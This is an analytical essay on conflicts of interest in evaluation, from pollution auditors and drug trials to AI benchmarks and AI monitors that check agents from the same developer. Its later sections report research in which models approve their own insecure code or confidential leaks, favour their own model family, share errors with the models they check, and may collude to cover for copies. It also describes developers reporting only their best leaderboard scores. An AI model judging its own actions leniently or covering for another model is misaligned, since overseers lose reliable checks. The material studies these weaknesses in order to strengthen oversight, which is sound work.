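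In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different audit system over two years. They studied all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for the new system. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

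Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took repeat measurements at some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, when only 19% belonged there. The engineers found that 59% of the plants were over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%.

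In Gujarat, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants it had been assigned than at plants under the old system, so better auditors don't explain the change. The terms of the job made a large difference to what the same firms reported, which suggests that the integrity of an evaluator's staff, which its defenders often cite, may not be enough to ensure accurate reports.

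Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from honest audits, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations.

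The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on each other. Without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, and without repeat measurements, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so something else might have caused the jump. The result therefore supports a complete package, such as the common fund with repeat tests that Kalkar and colleagues propose, much more strongly than it supports central payment alone.

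Like Gujarat's auditors, AI evaluators depend for their next job on the company they examine. But METR takes no fee from developers, and nobody has shown that an AI evaluator invented results. A second team can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney a week later, whereas a second team of AI evaluators needs the developer's permission and may have to judge something less definite than soot concentration. Gujarat also had more willing auditors than the experiment needed, while AI evaluators are scarce.

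### Favourable results without false data

Drug companies can get favourable results from trials that look sound. This is closer to what critics fear from AI developers than the false numbers Gujarat's auditors filed. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

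The reviewers then checked whether the sponsored studies used weaker methods. They found no difference on most standard measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Sponsored studies did better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment), but the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

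That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because nobody assigned sponsors at random and companies may pay for trials of drugs that are more likely to work. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They couldn't tell whether sponsored studies reported harms differently, because only four papers covered the question.

An AI developer has at least as much freedom as a drug company in how it tests its product, and a reader with a checklist of good practice might find nothing wrong with the tests. But while a drug company nearly always wants its product to do well, a developer may prefer a low score on some tests, such as whether its model can help build a weapon. It wants a high score on a mathematics test it will advertise, but evidence that developers inflate such scores wouldn't show that they deflate scores on weapons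 tests.

### What credit ratings add

Credit ratings allow a more direct test, because they can be checked against whether the bonds eventually default. Until 1974, investors paid the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and no different afterwards. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, which were those that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality.

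*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied both agencies' adoption of issuer payment and found that their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that investors paid. It therefore interprets the same increase in ratings as a sign that they had become more informative.

*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) gives stronger evidence from India, where rating agencies also sold other services to some of the companies they rated. An agency that sold a company these services rated it higher than agencies that did not. An earlier version by Becker and Baghai puts the average difference at 0.3 notches, where one notch is the smallest step on the rating scale. Companies that bought the services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so the higher ratings did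 not simply reflect favorable information the agencies had learned. The rating difference and the extra defaults both grew with the amount paid.

The two studies of issuer payment suggest different effects, and both may apply to AI. An evaluator on good terms with a developer may see more and so report more accurately, but may also give the developer the benefit of the doubt. METR's first engagements with developers showed signs of both effects.

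But a rating agency's mistakes become visible when borrowers default, while a few years without a catastrophe would not show that an evaluator had underestimated the risk.

### When company staff act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. At Boeing, the engineers who did this had a legal duty to the FAA but were paid by the company. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

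A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA had known of worrying evidence and not passed it on to the agency. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the authorised engineers who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

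This is one disaster, with no comparison group, so it can't show how often such ties distort certification. Delegation was also only part of the problem. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and an inspector with no ties to Boeing could have been misled too. Still, the case shows that a formal duty to a regulator may not be enough when an employer controls someone's career. Staff who test models at AI developers usually lack even that duty. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual engineers, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them.

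### When a party's own system is the evidence

The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often blamed the person running the branch. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in these cases, and it prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015.

One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. At her trial in 2010, a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, testified for the prosecution about Horizon's reliability. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had known of bugs in Horizon and left them out of his statements in other cases, and that it should not rely on him again. The Post Office did not tell Misra. Jenkins has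 since said that nobody properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. To produce that evidence, a defendant needed records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

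The Horizon case shows how long an error can last when the same two organisations run a system, hold its records and vouch for it, though it doesn't prove that Fujitsu's contract changed what Jenkins said. An AI developer is in a similar position when it says that its monitor would have caught a dangerous action. Outsiders can't test that claim without the monitor's records, including records of the actions it didn't flag. The comparison has limits, because a developer reporting on its model isn't usually trying to convict anyone, and a mistake in its favour may have no identifiable victim who would spend years fighting it.

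### A benchmark that one developer owned

The clearest example of an undisclosed tie in AI is FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests models on very hard mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2% and that OpenAI's o3 then scored just over 25% in the company's demonstration. The public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only when the company unveiled o3.

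Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The Decoder reported a claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said that its contract would have let it tell them an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have communicated better.

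None of this shows that the o3 score was false. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the model's development, and Epoch was free to test any model and publish the results. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that test used a different model from the demonstration, a different problem set and probably a different amount of computing power. The tie did give OpenAI an advantage over its rivals that readers didn't know about. Withholding the 50 solutions was a better remedy than an apology because it let Epoch run a test to which no developer had the answers.

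### Evaluators that also sell training data

Some companies rank AI models and also sell developers the data to train them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard and lists OpenAI and Cohere among its customers. Its position resembles that of the Indian rating agencies, whose other sales were associated with higher ratings. A data company has a reason to design tests on which its clients do well. Even without that motive, its tests could favor clients, because the people who write its training examples may share tastes with those who judge the answers, or be the same people.

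To test that second possibility, the researchers simulated two companies, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the staff of one and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the staff of the other. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models' answers to 805 new questions. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 51% of the time.

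The researchers calculated a "self-bias" of about 11% for Claude and 13% for GPT-4o. But both figures come from the same disagreement, in which each judge chose its own model 93 more times than the other judge chose that model. The experiment shows that the judges' preferences differed, but it can't show which of them was biased. It also used AI models in place of human staff. Nobody has measured whether a real data company favours its clients, so the Indian study of credit ratings remains the best evidence that it might.

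### Choosing which score to publish

Even with an honest evaluator, a developer can gain an advantage if it can choose which of its results become public. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, rates models by showing users answers from two anonymous models and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions and published only the score of the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. Most of them worked for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, and the paper disclosed this.

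Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and luck in the voting typically moves each rating about 10 points up or down. The highest of the 27 ratings will be roughly 20 points above the true rating on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 38-point gap means the higher-rated version would beat the other about 55% of the time.

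The leaderboard's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error, and that any developer could test privately. They estimated that choosing among 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. They also objected to the paper's simulation, in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how widely the versions varied. That objection is fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is also inconsistent about the simulation, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

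New votes remove the part of a score that comes from luck, but not a real difference between versions. LMArena sees nothing wrong with a developer finding its best model. The problem arises when the version that wins on the leaderboard isn't the one people get, as happened with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to please human voters. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

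The dispute is about control over which results are published, and it doesn't show that Chatbot Arena favoured anyone for money. A developer that commissions several outside safety assessments and publishes only one would have the same advantage.

### Do developers score their own models higher?

The most direct test would compare a developer's score for a model with an outsider's score for the same model on the same questions. Such comparisons are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Among 181 sets of scores from more than one organisation, 52% differed by more than 5%, the paper's threshold for a notable difference. The paper doesn't report whether developers' scores tended to be higher.

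They did find a difference in how much people could check. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders gave on average 17% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Developers gave none, so their scores are even harder to check.

Large gaps between reported scores can arise without any conflict of interest. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which gathered published scores for comparison, found that OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-120B had scored 58.29 on one benchmark in a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. Neither score came from OpenAI. If a developer's score were 13 points above an outsider's, the gap would be little evidence of bias unless the test conditions matched.

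*One prompt is not enough* (2026) comes closer to testing for inflated scores. The researchers reran tests of embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search or compare it, using many wordings of the instructions. Most models' published scores were above the median across wordings, as one would expect if developers had tried several and reported the best. They may have done so innocently, by publishing whichever wording had worked best during development. Developers might also be better at writing instructions for their own models, in which case the higher score would be a fair measure of what the model can do.

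*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides the best contrary evidence. It estimated models' general ability from two groups of recent benchmarks, nine on which leading developers had published scores and ten on which they hadn't. If developers were tuning their models to the tests they advertise, or reporting selectively, the models should look more able on the first group. They did, but only by 0.12 units, which is less than three months of progress at the rate the paper measured and small enough to be chance. This counts against large-scale gaming, though 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect. The paper also doesn't test whether a developer gets higher scores than an outsider who runs the same benchmark.

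All of these studies are about ability, where developers generally want high scores. I know of no comparable study of dangerous abilities or alignment, so the evidence is weakest on the topics where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Disclosing a tie is the easiest remedy, and most of the AI evaluators' own rules rely on it, but the evidence from other fields is discouraging. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, India has required rating agencies since 2010 to disclose whether they sell other services to a company they rate. Baghai and Becker used those disclosures to find that agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services from them, so the bias existed even though the ties were public. Their study doesn't show whether the bias would have been larger without disclosure.

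In medicine, journals and regulators have tried trial registers, the release of raw data and greater transparency about funding. Joel Lexchin, one of the Cochrane reviewers, told CMAJ that the changes of the previous decade "haven't made any difference". That may be too strong, since the review's main figures compare sponsors with each other, not one period with another. In the University of Sydney's *Pharma funding biases results of drug trials* (2017), his co-author Lisa Bero called for tools for judging a study's risk of bias that account for its funding source.

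Readers who know about a tie can be careful, but they don't know how far to adjust the result. They need the evidence too. If a developer had to publish the scores of all 27 private versions, readers could estimate how much luck might have helped the winner. Singh and colleagues recommended a rule of that kind. The leaderboard, now called Arena, has made only a partial change. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions anonymously and receive the results in private. If they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, but readers still can't see how the other versions did.

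## Does a monitor from the same developer miss the same errors?

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who had money at stake, a monitor has no fee to earn or job to lose. If a Claude model approves a dangerous command from another Claude model, it is more likely that the two made the same mistake because of similar training than that the monitor was protecting Anthropic's revenue.

A monitor from the same developer can work in two ways. A model can review its own action in the conversation where it took that action, or a fresh copy or closely related model can read the record separately. There is good evidence against having a model review itself in the same conversation, and developers can easily avoid doing so. It is less clear how much they would gain by replacing a closely related model with another company's.

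### When a model reviews what it has just done

People who use AI to write code often ask it to check its own work before they accept it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of review on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding tool.

In one test, a model wrote a patch for a bug in real software and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed whether the patch worked. The researchers varied only the context in which the model rated the patch. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a new conversation as if the user had supplied it. In the other versions, it appeared as the model's own earlier output, or the model wrote and rated it in a single reply.

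The researchers measured the quality of the ratings by AUROC, the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ratings give 1. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, so the ratings put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier output, and to 0.89, or about 11 misordered pairs in 100, when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, which is especially bad for a safety check because more faulty patches can pass.

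Judgments about danger shifted too. In one setting, the researchers planted requests for insecure code in code comments and kept the patches in which the model had complied. Models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

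Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect. Its average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt credited the patch to that model, to another AI or to nobody. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced. It often disappeared when the researchers put another model's patch in the same place in the conversation, so the conversation's layout can't fully explain it. Khullar and colleagues think the models somehow recognise their own answers.

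The usual way of testing monitors can miss this weakness. Testers collect a fixed set of good and bad actions, often written by people or other models, and see how many bad ones the monitor catches. When Khullar and colleagues did this, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when they presented the patches as the monitor's own work. The weakness appeared only when the model rated patches it had actually written.

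Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 100 faulty patches from another model and flags every patch that scores below 5. The monitor catches 95, of which 30 scored 3 or 4. In use, the monitor reviews patches it has just written itself, and it scores the faulty ones two points higher. Patches that would have scored 3 or 4 now pass, so it catches only 65 of every 100. The developer measured the monitor honestly, but set the cutoff using another model's patches, which couldn't reveal that the monitor scores its own more leniently.

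Giving the monitor more room to reason did not reliably help. Moving the action into a new conversation did help, but it takes more computing because the monitor can't reuse the processing already done for the agent. Anthropic describes the classifier in Claude Code as running separately from the agent, and OpenAI says the same of the monitor for its coding agents, so both probably avoid most of this bias. The experiments by Khullar and colleagues were short and simple. They did not include the long sessions that real agents run, and had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions unprompted.

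### Whether models favour their relatives

Running the monitor in a separate conversation removes any commitment to an earlier answer, but the monitor is still similar to the model it checks. Researchers have mostly studied that similarity by asking models to grade answers.

A model may rank its own answers highly because they are good, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written them. If seven outside judges place an answer fourth on average and its author places it third, the author has favoured it by one place, however good it is. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. In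 simulated consultations with patients, the figure was between 0.53 and 0.62. Revealing who had written each answer slightly reduced the preference.

Models also favour answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. Judges gave answers from their own family 55% of the available points on average, and answers from other families 48%. Judges also found their own family's text more predictable, assigning roughly twice the probability to each piece of it. Adjusting for this removed 61% of the estimated preference. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove cause, but it suggests that much of the favouritism comes from the text's familiarity. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55% of cases.

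Some evidence points the other way. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) noted that a judge that can't answer a question may choose a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it. The paper compared how judges treated their own wrong answers with how they treated another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier research still showed a statistically significant self-preference, though those examples accounted for about 90% of the measured effect. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference persisted where the judge did badly at the task itself. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested answers from three models and found no preference for answers from the judge's own model family.

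Few of these studies asked models to look for danger, which is a monitor's job. *CAREBench* (2026) comes closer, because the models acting as judges decided whether answers to prompts about child safety were acceptable. They were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model gave bad answers. This leniency was too small to change which models looked safest overall. But a monitor judges one action at a time, and a little leniency can change its decision on an action close to the cutoff.

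### When a relative checks the answer

A monitor that prefers one acceptable answer to another is less worrying than one that approves a wrong answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied the approval of wrong answers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to university science. One model solved each problem and another decided whether the solution was correct. They measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the solver's overall accuracy. For example, if a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted solutions are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

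Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. More capable models wrongly accepted more of their own mistakes and those of models in the same family, but slightly fewer mistakes from other families. Across pairs of models, checkers accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

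Part of the result has an innocent explanation. Strong models often check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to catch. The Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their answers. But the errors that remain are the ones the model can't detect, and those are the errors a monitor needs to catch.

Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. When a monitor decides whether an unfamiliar command will damage a particular company's system, the task may be closer to factual recall.

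### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

How much a second model helps depends on how often it errs and whether it errs on the same cases as the first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes this for two models that each judge the same false claim. False agreement occurs when both accept it.

Let E<sub>1</sub> equal 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E<sub>2</sub> in the same way for the second model. Their averages are the error rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>. The product E<sub>1</sub>E<sub>2</sub> equals 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of the two errors is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both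 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

FA = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))√(p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap that comes from making the same mistakes.

Suppose an agent accepts 10% of false claims and its monitor accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims (0.10 × 0.05). If their errors are positively correlated, that share rises by the correlation times the product of the errors' standard deviations, which is about 0.065 (0.3 × 0.218). A correlation of 0.26 raises the share to about 2.2%, and a correlation of 0.36 raises it to about 2.9%. It can't exceed 5%, because the monitor accepts only 5% of false claims.

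| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept, per 1,000 | Share of the monitor's own errors that the agent avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 22 | 56% |
| 0.36 | 29 | 43% |
| 0.69, the maximum here | 50 | 0% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. To compare families, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

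False agreement barely changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second kind of probe, the correlation again fell, but false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%. One reason is that two families contained only one model each, and these models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in cross-family pairs. When the researchers left them out, cross-family pairs were about one percentage point better with the first probe and no better with the second. Individual pairs varied far more, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn more by testing the particular pair it plans to use than by checking that the two models come from different families.

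This result conflicts with Lu and colleagues' result less than it seems to. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models the same fixed claims, and they note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. Lu and colleagues' experiment is closer to real monitoring, because a monitor also judges another model's output. A monitor from another model family probably helps more than the one-point difference suggests, though neither study tested monitors of working agents.

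Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They showed each model a claim and its opposite, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models both accept the false half of 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true half. The 6 contradictions prove that the models share errors, but the other 4 shared errors look exactly like agreement on the truth. An outside evaluator would need only the models' verdicts to run this check, but the check would miss most of the errors of two models that are consistently wrong.

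### How much of the problem is the shared developer

Two studies from 2025 were the first to measure shared errors on a large scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

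Models from the same developer were more likely to agree on errors, but only by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Sharing a basic design added another 8 points on the second leaderboard, where that information was available. Most of the agreement above chance therefore also occurred between models from different companies. Accurate models agreed on errors more than weak ones did.

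Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. A judge that would have chosen the same wrong answer marks it as correct, so judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they couldn't recognise correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. The second finding complicates any plan to have an older, trusted model monitor a newer one.

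In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers warned that people may hand more oversight to AI just as models' mistakes become more alike. They acknowledged that their findings were correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse.

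Later work strongly supports the finding that models from different companies share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on the same question less than once, but it happened 51 times. The effective number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. The most accurate single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

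*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same pattern in models released this year. It compared ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a classifier from another company that returns only probabilities. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors. Both studies counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with human raters, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the raters used a different standard or the question had no clear answer.

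Sharing a developer still makes errors overlap somewhat more. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the errors of 21 automated judges had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. By the formula above, two judges from the same family provide 1.3 effective votes, and two from different families provide 1.5.

The claim that errors converge as models improve has less support. Recent models share many errors, but these later studies did not track how the correlation changed between model generations. Lu and colleagues also found that stronger models were better at checking other families' work even as they became worse at checking their own, which complicates the warning.

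### The evaluators of Claude Opus 4.8

Similar questions arise before release, because Anthropic used Claude models for much of the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised the new model's training records so that staff could look for strange behaviour, and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles. Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with any request probed Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a draft of the assessment. This extends the practice of having Opus 4.6 debug its own tests.

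The main objection is that agreement among these models may show only that Claude models are consistent with one another. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both treat a risky shortcut as normal, the summary may leave it out and the audit may score it as harmless. Anthropic acknowledged that scores from Opus 4.7 could reflect that model's biases, but it treated the problem as small, partly because of a test of self-preference.

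One test measured whether a Claude model rates a record more favourably after reading that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

Labels were not the main problem, so Anthropic's reassuring result about them settles little. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote something hardly changed its ratings, but that the ratings changed a great deal when the model was judging its own recent work. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the models favoured their own answers without any label, and slightly less with one. A model could therefore pass Anthropic's test and still prefer familiar text or miss all the same errors as the model it was judging. A better test would have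 people and unrelated models score a random sample of the same records, and then examine the cases that the Claude judges had passed.

None of this shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a testing company, also evaluated it on a smaller scale. They chose some of their own tests, which partly addresses the problem. Anthropic later described Claude Opus 5 as "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", so it still relies heavily on such audits for its conclusions. If Claude models keep doing the probing and scoring, part of any improvement in the results could come from new models behaving in ways that older ones fail to question.

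### Choosing between a relative and an outsider

Using another company's monitor removes one commercial conflict, because that company earns nothing from sales of the monitored model. It may also reduce the risk of collusion, in which a model with its own goals recognises a copy of itself and covers for it. Khullar and colleagues point out that a monitor can judge its own work too leniently without any such plan, so evidence that a model isn't scheming doesn't prove that a copy of it will monitor reliably.

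Using an outside company's model as the monitor doesn't entirely remove the commercial tie. The developer would still choose the monitor, write its instructions, set the cutoff and decide who sees the flags. If false alarms annoy customers, the developer can make the outside model as lenient as its own. The outside company might also want to keep the developer as a customer or, if it is a rival, to make the developer's model look dangerous.

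A monitor from the same developer has practical advantages. The developer can run it on its own machines, paying only for the computing, give it the agent's unedited reasoning, and retrain it when staff find a new kind of failure. An outside monitor would need the same records, which may contain customers' data and the developer's unreleased code. The developer could avoid sharing them by running an open model privately, but that model might be less capable than the developer's own.

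A monitor's accuracy can easily matter more than how much its errors differ from the agent's. In the earlier example, the agent accepted 10% of false claims, the monitor accepted 5%, and their correlation was 0.36, so both accepted about 2.9%. An equally accurate outside monitor with a correlation of 0.26 would cut these shared errors by about a quarter. But if the outside monitor accepted 8% of false claims, the shared errors would stay at about 2.9%. Above 8%, switching to the outside monitor would make oversight worse, even though it would look more independent.

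Cost is becoming a weaker reason to refuse an outside monitor. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as Jev and a similar classifier from Perplexity, and were significantly more accurate in only a minority of comparisons. A developer could afford to run a cheap outside classifier on every action its agents take. But because the classifiers and language models shared so many errors, combining them improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. An outsider's model is worth adding where it is about as accurate as the developer's, and the developer can learn this only by testing both on its own agents' recent actions.

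### Whether the bias test fits a fault without a motive

The rule against bias developed around human motives such as money, loyalty and vindication, which a monitor does not have in the ordinary sense. The Australian test is wider than these motives. Its first step is to identify what might lead the decision-maker to decide a case other than on its merits, and *Ebner* did not limit this to financial interests.

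The self-attribution experiments fit the test surprisingly well. The factor is that the model has just taken the action it is judging. The connection is that the model rates the same action differently depending on whether it appears as the model's own, and this difference can't reflect the merits because they haven't changed. The fear is reasonable because researchers have measured the effect. A court would have trouble getting comparable evidence about a human judge, since it can't show the judge the same case twice and change only the judge's role in it.

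Family preference also suggests, though less strongly, that a monitor from the same developer may miss the same errors. If a judge ranks an answer higher than outside judges do because the text is familiar, it is responding to something other than quality. However, some studies found only a small effect, and one found none.

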